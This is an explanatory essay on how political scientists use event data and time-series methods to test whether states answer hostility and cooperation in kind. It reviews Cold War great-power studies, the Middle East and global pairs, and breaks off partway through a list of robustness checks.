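# Do states answer in kind? Event-data evidence on reciprocity in conflict and cooperation

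## How researchers measure whether states answer in kind

Reciprocity in international relations means that a state responds to hostility with hostility and to cooperation with cooperation. Scholars study it in arms races, trade, international law and the escalation of crises. No world government enforces agreements between states, so scholars often use reciprocity to explain why agreements last. A government that expects an answer in kind has a reason to keep its agreements. Reciprocity can also fuel a conflict, as each side retaliates for the other's last attack. Since the 1970s, political scientists have looked for reciprocity in event data, which are dated records of one actor's actions towards another that coders take from news reports and sort by type.

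In 1980 the political scientist Dina Zinnes pointed out that reciprocity did well in formal models and laboratory games, but studies of real states disagreed on whether governments practise it. The best-known reciprocal strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod held in 1980 for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both end up worse off if both cheat.

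Studies of real states disagreed widely. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, use a table from a 1990 book by Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman that sorts earlier studies by result. For relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China, the table has four entries under reciprocity as a general norm, four under reciprocity among some states and four under no reciprocity. For other pairs of states, the counts are five, two and two. Crescenzi and colleagues attribute the mixed findings to differences in how researchers conceived of reciprocity. If they are right, part of the dispute is about measurement, so it helps to know how researchers turn news reports into findings.

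### From a news sentence to a record

An event record has four parts: a date, a source (who acted), a target (towards whom) and a code for the type of action. Schrodt and Gerner (2000), in *Analyzing International Event Data*, show how a news report becomes a record, using an example from the weeks before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. On 23 July, Reuters reported that Iraqi newspapers had denounced Kuwait's foreign minister as an American agent. The coder enters Iraq as the source and Kuwait as the target, then finds the code that fits the verb. "Denounce" falls under code 122, so the record is "900723 IRQ KUW 122". The record omits the rest of the sentence, including the fact that the denunciation came from newspapers rather than an Iraqi minister.

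Their sample for 17 July to 2 August contains five Iraqi actions towards Kuwait (a charge, a denunciation, a warning, a troop build-up and the invasion) and one Kuwaiti action towards Iraq, the refusal of Iraqi demands on 1 August. Researchers treat the two directions as separate directed pairs because a test of reciprocity has to compare what a state does with what the other does in return. But a researcher who looked only at Iraq and Kuwait would miss Iraq's assurance to Egypt on 25 July that it would not attack Kuwait, because the data record it as a friendly act towards Egypt.

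People coded the early event data by hand, which was slow. Charles McClelland began the World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) at the University of Southern California, using the *New York Times* as its source. His *World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS) Project, 1966-1978* describes a collection of 98,043 events. The coding scheme has 63 categories, from "surrender" to "military attack". Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB) is larger, with about 350,000 international events for 1948–78 from more than 70 sources, and it places each event on an ordered scale from cooperation to war. Coding manuals often ran to 50 pages or more. Schrodt and Gerner report that, after enough training, two coders would assign the same code to a report in 80 to 90 per cent of cases.

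In the 1990s, software took over most of this work. Schrodt and Gerner's project, the Kansas Event Data System (KEDS), used dictionaries of phrases that identify actors and actions. A developer ran the program on test sentences and corrected the dictionaries wherever it erred. The developer then froze the dictionaries and coded the whole collection in one pass, so that the same rules applied to every event. After ten years, Schrodt and Gerner judged machine coding superior to human coding because it was more consistent, although they had originally expected it to be a cheap but inferior substitute.

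Two much larger machine-coded collections followed, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS) and the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT). Both use a newer list of codes, CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations), which groups actions into verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* (Frank, Obradovich and colleagues, 2018) used ICEWS data on interactions between states from 1995 to 2015. Even large collections have faults, because people and programs both miscode sentences and the press reports only a small and uneven part of what governments do.

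### From records to a score

Regression needs numbers, so researchers usually convert event codes using a scale that gives each type of action a weight. The most widely used scale comes from *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data* (Goldstein, 1992). Goldstein asked a small panel of international relations faculty to rate the WEIS categories, and the resulting weights run from −10.0 for a military attack to +8.3 for military assistance. Researchers then combine the weights of all events in a day, week or month into a net cooperation score for each directed pair of states, a step called temporal aggregation.

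Here is an invented week between two states, A and B, with the weights from *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data*.

| Day | Direction | Action (WEIS code) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A to B | Threatens a specific nonmilitary sanction (172) | −5.8 |
| Tuesday | A to B | Cuts off aid (193) | −5.6 |
| Tuesday | B to A | Criticises (121) | −2.2 |
| Wednesday | B to A | Denounces (122) | −3.4 |
| Wednesday | B to A | Makes a formal protest (132) | −2.4 |
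| Thursday | B to A | Cancels a planned event (191) | −2.2 |
| Thursday | B to A | Criticises again (121) | −2.2 |
| Friday | A to B | Meets (031) | +1.0 |
| Friday | B to A | Meets (031) | +1.0 |

The weights for A's actions towards B sum to −10.4, and those for B's actions towards A sum to −11.4, so by this measure B gave back slightly more hostility than it received. Averaging the same weights makes B look much milder, at −1.9 across its six actions compared with −3.5 across A's three. A sum grows with the number of reports, so a state that complains often can match one that acts harshly. Averaging removes this effect, but it also scores ten attacks in a week the same as one.

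Researchers must also choose how to score days without news. Those who sum scores would normally enter zero for A's Wednesday and Thursday, which treats silence as neutral. Frank and colleagues average each day's scores and fill empty days by drawing a straight line between the nearest days with news. This gives A −3.4 on Wednesday and −1.2 on Thursday, which treats silence as lingering hostility, although reporters noticed no action by A on either day. Either interpretation can be right, and the record does not show which.

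Summing the weights also hides the order of events and the contrast between them. Schrodt and Gerner note that two weeks of conflict followed by two weeks of reconciliation could in principle sum to about zero, the same score as a month in which nothing happened. They also repeat an old joke that three riots equal a nuclear war on the COPDAB scale, which gives inciting riots a weight of 44 and full-scale war a weight of 102. Goldstein's scale has the same weakness, since five criticisms at −2.2 each outweigh one military attack.

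Schrodt and Gerner tested how much the choice of weights matters. They reduced Middle East events from 1979–95 to monthly figures under six weighting schemes, then checked how well each scheme sorted the months into phases of conflict that they had defined beforehand. Goldstein's weights put 85.6 per cent of cases in the right phase, while a simple count, in which every event is worth 1, put 94.4 per cent there. The figure for data with shuffled dates was 61.0 per cent. This suggests that the exact weights matter little for identifying phases, but a simple count could not distinguish an answer in kind from its opposite, because it gives cooperative and hostile events the same value. Goldstein tested his new scale on reciprocity itself by repeating several studies of great powers, and found a slight increase in statistical significance.

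Schrodt (2007), in *Draft 0.5B1 of a CAMEO scale*, writes that he built the version for CAMEO codes "in an ad hoc manner on a slow afternoon with a deadline approaching". He matched the codes that had WEIS equivalents and filled in the rest. Another project had tried to get better weights by surveying experts, but the experts' estimates never converged. Schrodt adds that he does not like scaled event data in general, which is a reason for caution when a result depends on small differences in scores.

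### The response equation

The statistical test descends from a model of arms races that Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in 1939. In its simplest form, one state's arms level X changes in response to its rival's level Y:

change in X = k·Y − m·X + g

Here k is how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, m is how much its own arms slow further arming (Richardson's "fatigue"), and g is a standing grievance or goodwill. The rival has an equation of the same form. If the product of the two reaction terms exceeds the product of the two fatigue terms, each round of arming provokes a larger one and the arms race escalates without limit. If it is smaller, the two states' arms settle at fixed levels. Crescenzi and colleagues observe that Richardson's model has not had great empirical support, but researchers who study events adopted its central idea that a state's conduct depends on its own past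 conduct and its rival's.

With net cooperation scores in place of arms, the basic equation is:

A(t) = c + a·A(t−1) + b·B(t−1) + e(t)

A(t) is A's behaviour towards B in the present period, and B(t−1) is B's behaviour towards A in the period before. The constant c is A's underlying disposition. The coefficient a measures inertia, the tendency of a state to repeat its previous behaviour. The coefficient b measures how A responds to B's previous behaviour, and e(t) is the part of A(t) that the other terms don't account for.

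The coefficient b measures how A responds to B's last behaviour. Hostile scores are negative and cooperative scores positive, so a positive b means reciprocity. Hostility from B lowers A's next score, and cooperation raises it. A negative b means an inverse response, in which A grows more cooperative after hostile treatment or exploits B's cooperation. If b is zero, B's last behaviour makes no difference once the equation has allowed for A's own.

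If c is 0, a is 0.5 and b is 0.3, the summed scores from the invented week give A a predicted score for the following week of 0.5 × (−10.4) + 0.3 × (−11.4), or about −8.6. If b is −0.3 instead, the prediction is about −1.8. If b is zero, it is −5.2. In that last case, A would still be hostile in the week after B's protests, and a newspaper reader might call that retaliation, but A would only be carrying on as before. Researchers include the inertia term to separate this kind of continuation from retaliation.

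Using a single b assumes that a state responds equally strongly to hostility and cooperation, so a state that punishes every hostile act but ignores every cooperative one would appear to be a moderate reciprocator. A negative b is also ambiguous, because it can result from either yielding to threats or taking advantage of cooperation.

### Several equations at once

B reacts to A as well, and either state may react to something that happened several periods ago. Vector autoregression (VAR) handles both by giving each directed pair its own equation and including several past periods, or lags, in every one:

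A(t) = c₁ + Σ aᵢ·A(t−i) + Σ bᵢ·B(t−i) + e₁(t)

B(t) = c₂ + Σ dᵢ·B(t−i) + Σ fᵢ·A(t−i) + e₂(t)

The sums run over the chosen number of lags. Third parties can be added in the same way. Three states make six directed pairs, so there are six equations, and the researcher can look for a triangular response, in which A changes its behaviour towards B after an event involving C. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, for example, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) applied the method to machine-coded events for 12 pairs of states. With four lags, each of the six equations has 24 coefficients plus a constant, and few of the coefficients mean much on their own.

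Researchers therefore test all of B's lags together. They fit A's equation with and without those lags, then check whether including them reduces the prediction error by more than chance would explain. If it does, B's behaviour is said to "Granger-cause" A's, after the economist Clive Granger. This means that B's past helps to predict A's behaviour beyond what A's own past predicts. It doesn't prove that B influenced A, because a third event that moved B first and A a week later could produce the same result. The test also doesn't show whether hostility by B predicts more or less hostility from A. To learn whether A answered in kind, researchers have to add up the coefficients on B's lags, or simulate a sudden hostile act by B and trace A's predicted behaviour over the following periods.

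VAR also divides time into equal periods, and Klinenberg, Berman and Klor (2024) warn in *Timing is Everything* that this may lead a researcher to mistake waiting for inaction. Frank and colleagues object that Granger tests assume each state's influence can be separated from the rest of the system, which they consider a poor fit for two states whose behaviour is interdependent. They instead use convergent cross mapping, which reconstructs one state's scores from the pattern of the other's. If the reconstruction correlates with the actual scores at 0.25 or more, they infer influence, and they label a pair reciprocal when influence runs both ways.

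### Response, response in kind and lasting cooperation

Cross mapping, like the Granger test, detects whether one state's behaviour bears on another's, but not whether the second state answers in kind. A state that reliably gave way under threat would pass either test, even though it did the opposite. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this limit, so they checked separately whether cooperation tended to follow cooperation, and conflict to follow conflict, over the next day, three days and week.

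Proof that two states answer each other in kind does not show whether they will get along. If A and B follow the same equation, with inertia of 0.5 and a response of 0.3, and neither suffers a shock, both scores settle at c ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.3), or five times the constant c. A pair with a constant of +2 settles at +10, a warm friendship, while a pair that reciprocates just as strongly but has a constant of −2 settles at −10, a standing feud. Without the response, the pairs would settle at +4 and −4, so in this model reciprocity magnifies the states' existing friendliness or hostility.

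Researchers therefore need separate evidence of whether cooperation lasts, such as whether a pair returns to friendly dealings after a clash, which Frank and colleagues also examined. This evidence is hard to interpret. If reciprocating pairs cooperate more than others, reciprocity may have steadied their relations, or they may have started with a higher constant, because of trade or an alliance, and would have cooperated anyway.

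## The case for reciprocity: the United States, the Soviet Union and China in the Cold War

Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman made the fullest case that great powers answer in kind, using relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. *Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman 1990) covered those relations from 1948 to 1987, with an added chapter on the late 1980s. *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman 1991) compared reciprocity with two rival explanations, bureaucratic routine and rational expectations. Under bureaucratic routine, ministries and armies keep doing what they did before, whatever the other side does. Under rational expectations, governments act on forecasts of each other's conduct. Goldstein and Freeman concluded that all three states followed "a relatively stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity".

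### Why China had to be in the model

Most earlier studies had looked only at the two superpowers. Goldstein and Freeman thought this a serious fault, because either superpower might be reacting to China. For example, a clash on the Chinese border might lead the Soviet government to seek better relations with the United States, and the US government might see an opening and become friendlier a month later. A researcher with only US–Soviet data would see Soviet cooperation followed by American cooperation and call it reciprocity, even though both governments were responding to the clash.

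With China included, each of the six equations allows one test for inertia, one for a direct response and four for triangular responses, which makes 24 triangular tests in all. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, about one of those 24 would be significant by chance, so a single triangular effect would be weak evidence.

The book draws on three event data sets, including COPDAB and WEIS. Neither of these two covers the whole Cold War, but where they overlap, researchers can check whether a response found in one also appears in the other. In *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff later extended COPDAB's US–Soviet series to 1989 and found that the series agreed with WEIS about as closely as it had in Goldstein and Freeman's comparison.

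Goldstein and Freeman used these records to calculate net cooperation scores that combine all areas of policy, so a trade concession can count as the answer to an arms proposal. William Dixon's 1986 study of US–Soviet relations gives some support to this choice. As Crescenzi and colleagues summarise it, both superpowers tended to answer political acts with political acts, but the United States often responded to military and cultural acts in another area. Counting only like-for-like replies would therefore have missed some US responses.

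### What the three states did

Goldstein and Freeman found that all three states answered in kind, usually meeting hostility with hostility. None showed an inverse response, in which a state becomes more cooperative after hostile treatment. This matters for the argument over coercion, because a government that expects its rival to yield to pressure is counting on an inverse response.

All three states also showed inertia. Goldstein later built a formal model on the book's evidence in *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), where he described the pattern as weak reciprocal responses combined with strong inertia. In the response equation, this means that coefficient a is large and b is small but positive.

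A small b can still add up to a large response. Suppose two states both have an inertia of 0.7 and a response of 0.1, and B commits a hostile act worth −10. A's score falls by only 1 point in the next month, but inertia keeps both states more hostile for many months, and each keeps responding to the other. Over all the following months, A's response adds up to −12.5 points, more than the original act. Strong inertia therefore makes reciprocity hard to see in any one month but prolongs its effects.

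Goldstein and Freeman found triangular reciprocity only in relations between the Soviet Union and China. As the United States cooperated more with each of them, the two became significantly more hostile to each other. Goldstein and Freeman interpret this as the Soviet Union and China punishing each other for cooperating with the United States. Crescenzi and colleagues infer that the United States mattered more in the triangle than the other two. The finding also means that better relations between two states can worsen relations with a third, an effect that a study of separate pairs would miss.

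The influence could also have run the other way, since a quarrel between Moscow and Beijing gave each a reason to seek better relations with Washington. The lags in the equations help to separate these two explanations by showing which change came first. They help less if a government acted on what it expected, for example if Chinese leaders became more hostile to the Soviet Union in anticipation of a US–Soviet summit.

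Goldstein and Freeman found two periods of stable reciprocity, from the mid-1950s to the late 1960s and from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. The breaks coincided with the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, when hostility among the three countries peaked. They also roughly matched changes of Soviet leader and of the party in the White House. The "relatively stable" mix is therefore best documented for the years between these wars, and is a less certain guide to how a great power responds at the height of a conflict.

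### How consistent the superpowers were

Goldstein looked more closely at the two superpowers in another 1991 article, *Reciprocity in Superpower Relations*, which also used event data. Over about 40 years, the United States had a stronger tendency to reciprocate than the Soviet Union. The United States reciprocated consistently at first but less so later, while the Soviet Union began inconsistently and became more consistent.

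Goldstein also defended the use of event data against critics who had objected that the records are full of error. He argued that random miscoding usually blurs a real response and makes it harder to detect, so it is unlikely to explain a response that researchers do find. Schneider and colleagues accept this argument but worry about bias in the sources, which is not random. If newspapers report a Soviet accusation mainly when the US government replies to it, the data will overstate how often the US replied.

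Schneider and colleagues also used monthly COPDAB scores to estimate how far Soviet behaviour towards the United States moved with US behaviour in the same month. Over the 504 months from 1948 to 1989, the coefficient was 0.24, so a US score ten points higher went with a Soviet score 2.4 points higher. They then repeated the estimate for each US president up to Reagan. In the table, a t-ratio above about 2 means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

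| US president | Soviet score per point of US score, same month | t-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Truman (from 1948) | 0.56 | 8.57 |
| Eisenhower | 0.25 | 4.10 |
| Kennedy | 0.39 | 1.86 |
| Johnson | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Nixon | 0.19 | 4.68 |
| Ford | 0.19 | 2.89 |
| Carter | 0.11 | 1.58 |
| Reagan | 0.46 | 5.10 |

Every coefficient is positive, which fits Goldstein and Freeman's finding that no state responded inversely, but the sizes vary widely. The coefficient for Johnson's presidency is close to zero, although those years fall mostly within the first period that Goldstein and Freeman considered stable. The strong link under Reagan agrees with Goldstein's finding that the Soviet Union became more consistent, but the even stronger link under Truman is harder to reconcile with it. However, strength is different from consistency, because a state can respond strongly on average while often failing to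 respond at all.

These figures compare behaviour in the same month, so they cannot show who was answering whom. A summit raises both countries' scores at once, and an American reply to a Soviet act looks the same as a Soviet reply to an American one. US behaviour in the previous month also helped to explain Soviet behaviour only under Reagan, with a coefficient of 0.21. The lack of this effect under other presidents may mean that most answers came within weeks, too soon to show up in monthly lags, or that part of the same-month link was never a response.

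The equation fits the whole period more closely because Schneider and colleagues searched the series for months that ran against the general pattern and gave those months separate terms. Two came during the Berlin crisis of 1948, when Soviet behaviour was unexpectedly cooperative. Two more came under Carter, when the US government denounced communist involvement in African civil wars in May 1977 and the treatment of Soviet dissidents in July 1978. In these two months, the Soviet score was about 79 points higher than the rest of the equation would predict, which means the Soviet government did not answer much of the American hostility in kind.

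Researchers also disagree about what a state responds to. Patchen and Bogumil (1995), in *Testing Alternative Models of Reciprocity Against Interaction During the Cold War*, applied three versions of reciprocity to US–Soviet events. The version that did best assumes that each side adjusts to the earlier gap between its own actions and its rival's. A state that had been more generous than its rival would become less generous, even if the rival's behaviour had not changed. But support for this version was limited, and the three versions agreed little with one another. The evidence that the superpowers reciprocated is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular account of how they did so.

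### Getting out of a feud

Because reciprocity alone can keep a feud going, Goldstein and Freeman paired it with the cooperative initiative, a friendly move that the other side has not yet earned. They argued that three schools of thought had independently reached the same advice. In game theory, for example, a tit-for-tat player opens by cooperating. In Richardson's equations, a cooperative initiative is a negative grievance, a push towards friendliness that does not depend on the rival's last move.

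The third school was psychological and followed Charles Osgood, who proposed "Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction" (GRIT) in 1962. A government that follows GRIT announces a series of conciliatory steps and carries them out however the other side first reacts, hoping that trust will grow and the rival will begin to respond. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni claimed in 1967 that John F. Kennedy had done something similar with his "Strategy of Peace" in 1963, and that the Soviet Union answered in proportion, at least for a while.

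The feuding pair from the previous section, with both states settled at −10, shows why persistence matters. If a single gesture raises A's score to +10 for one month, B's score rises to −4 the next month. Both then slide back, reaching about −9.3 after a year. If A instead holds its score at +10 every month, as GRIT would require, B moves to −4, −1 and +0.5 over the first three months and eventually settles at +2. B is then friendly, but A is still giving much more than it gets. Once A stops, both states drift back towards −10.

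Goldstein and Freeman ran simulations of this kind with their estimates for the three powers, comparing tit-for-tat with several forms of GRIT. Extended GRIT produced a trend towards cooperation that lasted as long as the unilateral measures continued. The most effective form was progressive GRIT, in which the initiator keeps raising its level of cooperation. Schneider and colleagues thought this unsurprising. The result follows from the equation, because a state that cooperates more gets more cooperation back when b is positive and fixed. The simulations cannot show whether a real rival would at some point stop responding and take the benefits, or how long voters and generals would tolerate a one-sided policy.

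### Six initiatives

Goldstein and Freeman also described what happened after six actual initiatives. Together the six cover every directed pair in the triangle.

| Date | Initiative | Direction | What it involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1955 | Zhou Enlai at the Bandung conference | China to US | Offer of talks on easing tension, especially over Taiwan |
| January 1957 | Zhou's trip to Eastern Europe | China to Soviet Union | Support for the Soviet bloc after the Hungarian uprising |
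| October 1966 | Lyndon Johnson's gestures of goodwill | US to Soviet Union | Easier East–West trade and a call for better relations |
| February 1972 | Richard Nixon's visit to China | US to China | First visit by a US president to the People's Republic |
| July 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev's testing moratorium | Soviet Union to US | A halt to Soviet nuclear tests |
| July 1986 | Gorbachev's Vladivostok speech | Soviet Union to China | Offers on troop withdrawals and the disputed river border |

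Some answers in kind came within months. The United States and China opened talks between their ambassadors in Geneva in August 1955, less than four months after Zhou's offer at Bandung, although the talks did not settle the dispute over Taiwan.

The testing moratorium had a much less encouraging start. *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (2019) recounts that Gorbachev halted Soviet tests from 6 August 1985, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and said the halt would last only until the end of the year unless the United States reciprocated. When Nikita Khrushchev had declared a moratorium in 1958, the Eisenhower administration joined it five months later, and the negotiations that followed led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The Reagan administration refused to join this one. The Soviet government extended it anyway, and Goldstein and Freeman judged the initiative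 favourably.

The moratorium is also a doubtful example of GRIT. In 1988 the political scientist Alexander George objected that it was too conditional to count as the kind of unilateral measure Osgood meant. A GRIT initiative is supposed to continue regardless of the other side's first reaction, but Gorbachev had publicly tied this one to an American response. His later extensions followed Osgood's advice more closely than his original offer had.

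Along the Soviet–Chinese border, the exchange was slower and less explicit. According to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Sino-Soviet Relations and U.S. Policy*, the Soviet Union withdrew divisions from Mongolia and reduced its forces in eastern Siberia, while China cut its ground forces overall. Most of these reductions were unilateral, and each government apparently assumed that the other would reciprocate at some point. Such an exchange can profoundly change a relationship, but a researcher would struggle to match any one cut to the cut that answered it.

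### Two steps forward, one step back

Goldstein and Freeman summed up the long-run pattern as "two steps forward, one step back". Relations among the three powers improved over the decades, but with repeated partial reversals. The US–Soviet record that Schneider and colleagues trace follows this pattern. The Austrian State Treaty and the Geneva summit of 1955 came a year before Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising. Khrushchev visited the United States in September 1959, but by the following May the two governments were quarrelling over an American U-2 spy plane. Tensions over Vietnam and Czechoslovakia followed the test ban of 1963, and after the arms agreements of 1972 relations declined again, ending in the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

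The setbacks became less severe over time. Soviet behaviour towards the United States reached its lowest point in the Berlin crisis of 1948 and came close to it in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Neither the war in Afghanistan nor the Soviet walkout from missile talks in 1983 produced as large a fall. The triangular finding suggests one source of the setbacks, since relations between Moscow and Beijing tended to worsen when either improved its relations with the United States.

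The Gorbachev years are the hardest test of the argument because so much else changed at the same time. Goldstein and Freeman described Soviet policy in the mid-1980s as a "super-version" of GRIT, a deliberate plan to transform relations through initiatives. Schneider and colleagues point out that Goldstein and Freeman did not test statistically whether the initiatives caused the change, and attempted such a test themselves. Their equation for Soviet behaviour included a permanent step from March 1985, when Gorbachev took office, and separate one-month terms for the main Soviet arms control proposals.

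Soviet behaviour towards the United States took a large and clear step, becoming about 35 points more cooperative and staying there, even after the equation allowed for US behaviour. The proposals made no detectable difference, either alone or alongside the step. Moving the step back to December 1984, when Gorbachev was already standing in for his ailing predecessor, gave almost the same result. The constant c in the response equation had changed. The Soviet Union became friendlier than American behaviour alone would explain, and the two countries then continued to reciprocate at a higher level of cooperation.

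This result weakens the claim that a series of well-chosen initiatives drove the change, but it leaves much of Goldstein and Freeman's case intact. Schneider and colleagues measured Soviet actions but not the American response, so their test cannot show whether the initiatives led the United States to cooperate. Hostile events may also have offset some of the initiatives' effect on the Soviet score. After the United States rejected the moratorium, for example, Soviet leaders accused the Reagan administration of inflexibility, which counts as a hostile event.

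Goldstein and Freeman argued that a "limited reciprocity regime" had taken hold among the three powers and that major hostility would not return. The equations alone do not justify that much optimism. Reciprocity cannot guarantee this outcome, because a state that answers cooperation with cooperation will also answer hostility with hostility. Their forecast depended on governments continuing to initiate cooperation, and the Soviet government, which had taken the boldest initiatives, ceased to exist in 1991.

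## The case for reciprocity: evidence from many pairs of states

The United States, the Soviet Union and China were unusually powerful and watched one another closely, so findings about them may not hold for other states. Researchers have since looked for reciprocity among smaller states, and then across dozens of pairs at once.

### Twelve pairs in the Middle East

In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues fitted VAR equations to 12 pairs, separately for 1979–90 and 1991–95. Reciprocity was widespread in both periods. In nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict, the two sides answered each other in kind, as they did in most of the others, which varied in power and in distance from each other. The Cold War ended and a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait around the break between the two periods, so the pattern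 doesn't seem to depend on one set of alignments.

The higher rate among enemies may partly reflect news coverage. States in conflict generate many reports, and a statistical test is more likely to find a response in a pair with many recorded events. Some pairs with few recorded events may also have reciprocated without the test detecting it.

The United States had less influence on these relationships than its power might suggest. Only a few pairs, Iraq with its neighbours and Israel with the Palestinians, showed a triangular response to US actions, although Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues considered these key cases.

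Neither reciprocity nor a response to the United States predicted whether a pair's relations would improve or worsen in the long run. Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues concluded that at least one of the two appeared to be necessary for greater long-term cooperation, but not sufficient. This fits the response equation, in which two hostile states that reciprocate will stay hostile unless something else changes.

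The conclusion that reciprocity is necessary for improvement is weaker than it sounds, because reciprocity was so common. Suppose 10 of the 12 pairs reciprocated and three pairs improved for unrelated reasons. The chance that all three would be reciprocators is 10/12 × 9/11 × 8/10, or about 55 per cent. Reciprocity would look necessary more often than not, even if it had nothing to do with the improvement. A stronger test would need many pairs that do not reciprocate.

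### How convergent cross mapping works

Frank and colleagues studied daily ICEWS scores for pairs of states from 1995 to 2015. They left out pairs with a gap of more than 100 days and pairs without news on at least half of all days. They then looked for influence using convergent cross mapping, a method that George Sugihara and colleagues introduced in 2012 and that ecologists have used.

The method works backwards from effects to causes. If water temperature affects the number of fish in a lake, a long record of fish numbers will contain traces of past temperatures, so a researcher can estimate those temperatures from the record. Likewise, if A's treatment of B influences B's treatment of A, the record of B's behaviour should contain traces of A's, so the researcher tests for A's influence on B by trying to reconstruct A's scores from B's.

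The supplement to *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* sets out the procedure:

1. Pick a day and take B's scores for that day and the days before it. Frank and colleagues used runs of 200 days.
2. Search B's record for the runs that most resemble this one. The method uses one more match than there are days in a run, so 201 here.
3. Give the closest matches the most weight. Each match first gets a value of exp(−d/d₁), where d is its distance from the chosen run and d₁ is the distance of the closest match. Dividing by the sum of these values makes the weights add up to 1.
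4. Look up A's score on the last day of each matching run and take the weighted average. This is the estimate of A's score on the chosen day.
5. Repeat for every day, then correlate the estimates with A's actual scores.

Here is an invented example with runs of two days, which need three matches. B's scores were −2 yesterday and −5 today.

| B's scores in the matching run | Distance from (−2, −5) | Weight | A's score on the last day |
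|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −4 | 1 | 0.67 | −4 |
| −4, −5 | 2 | 0.24 | −3 |
| −2, −8 | 3 | 0.09 | +1 |

The weighted average is about −3.3. If A's actual score today was −3, the estimate from B's record is good. If the estimates remain good over thousands of days, the researcher infers that A influences B.

The method's inventors suggested the cut-off of 0.25 for noisy data. This standard is modest, because at that correlation the estimates account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the actual scores.

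Frank and colleagues don't count the United States and Saudi Arabia as a reciprocal pair, because they infer that the United States influenced Saudi Arabia but not the reverse. Estimates of US behaviour from the Saudi record had a correlation of 0.42 with actual US behaviour, but estimates of Saudi behaviour from the US record had a correlation of only 0.15 with actual Saudi behaviour.

"Convergent" means that the estimates should improve, up to a point, as the record gets longer. Frank and colleagues decide each case by the size of the correlation, not by whether the estimates improve, which makes it harder to rule out that two series merely drift together.

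### What the 47 pairs did

In 47 pairs, each state influenced the other. Some of these pairs were neighbours, such as Russia and Ukraine, while others were far apart, such as China and the United Kingdom. Frank and colleagues then compared how these 47 pairs and the remaining pairs behaved over the first day, three days and week after a cooperative or hostile event.

After cooperation, the reciprocating pairs were more likely than the others to cooperate again and less likely to clash. They also cooperated more often than the average for all states in the data, while the other pairs cooperated less often than average. Frank and colleagues interpret this as a sign that non-reciprocating states tend to exploit each other's cooperation.

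After conflict, the reciprocating pairs were more likely to have further conflict, as tit-for-tat would suggest, but also more likely to cooperate. Both are possible because two governments can exchange protests and hold talks in the same week. Frank and colleagues describe this combination as punishment followed by forgiveness.

Reciprocating pairs were forgiving only relative to the others. When Frank and colleagues compared each pair with its own usual behaviour, cooperation after a conflict was roughly 25 to 45 percentage points below normal across both groups, though it fell less in the reciprocating pairs. This comparison partly corrects for some pairs being friendlier to begin with. By the same measure, reciprocating pairs were also more likely than the others to answer cooperation with cooperation and conflict with conflict.

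States in these pairs also mirrored particular kinds of action. Material conflict, such as an armed attack, was more likely to follow material conflict, and the same was true of material cooperation, verbal conflict and verbal cooperation. The pattern therefore extends beyond praise and complaints, which are easy for governments to make.

The cross mapping gives some reason to suspect influence. But unlike the response equation, these rates do not account for inertia, so they alone cannot distinguish an answer in kind from a conflict that one side keeps going.

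The rates are also averages over groups of pairs. They make it unlikely that inverse responses are the general pattern among the 47 pairs, but a few pairs could still include a state that yields to hostility or exploits cooperation.

### How much depends on the cut-off

The supplement lists both correlations for 103 pairs, which makes it possible to see how the number of reciprocating pairs changes with the cut-off.

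| Minimum correlation in both directions | Pairs that pass, out of 103 |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 65 |
| 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.30 | 38 |

The count at 0.25 is slightly above the 47 in the main paper. At any of these cut-offs, reciprocity is common among the listed pairs, but the exact number has no special meaning.

These 103 pairs are also a small and unusual group. The 193 members of the United Nations form about 18,500 pairs, most of which appear in the news too rarely for this method. Frank and colleagues call 47 a lower bound because their method may miss states that deal with each other only occasionally. That is reasonable if all 47 are real cases, but the true number could be lower if some are false positives. The results can't show how common reciprocity is among states that rarely interact.

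Which pairs pass is more surprising than how many. None of the three pairs from the Cold War triangle does:

| Pair | First state's influence on the second | Second state's influence on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and China | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| United States and Russia | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| United States and China | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Israel and Palestine | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| India and Pakistan | 0.26 | 0.21 |
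| Latvia and Lithuania | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Tanzania and Kenya | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity among all three great powers, although they studied an earlier period and used a different method. Israel and the Palestinians often exchanged attacks, so it would be odd if Latvia and Lithuania responded to each other much more strongly than Israel and the Palestinians did.

The way Frank and colleagues treated days without news may explain part of this. They filled those days with straight lines, which are easier to reconstruct than scores that jump around, and pairs with little news have more such days. Meetings can add to the effect, because coders usually record a cooperative act in each direction on the day two governments meet. Two states that mostly make the news by meeting will therefore have similar scores whether or not either is responding to the other. Frank and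 colleagues repeated the analysis with curves in place of straight lines, and their main results held, but this check doesn't remove the concern because curves are smooth too.

Their other checks deal with different risks:

- **Noise:** They added random error to a simulated system with known causes. The method's ability to detect those causes declined only slowly as the error grew.
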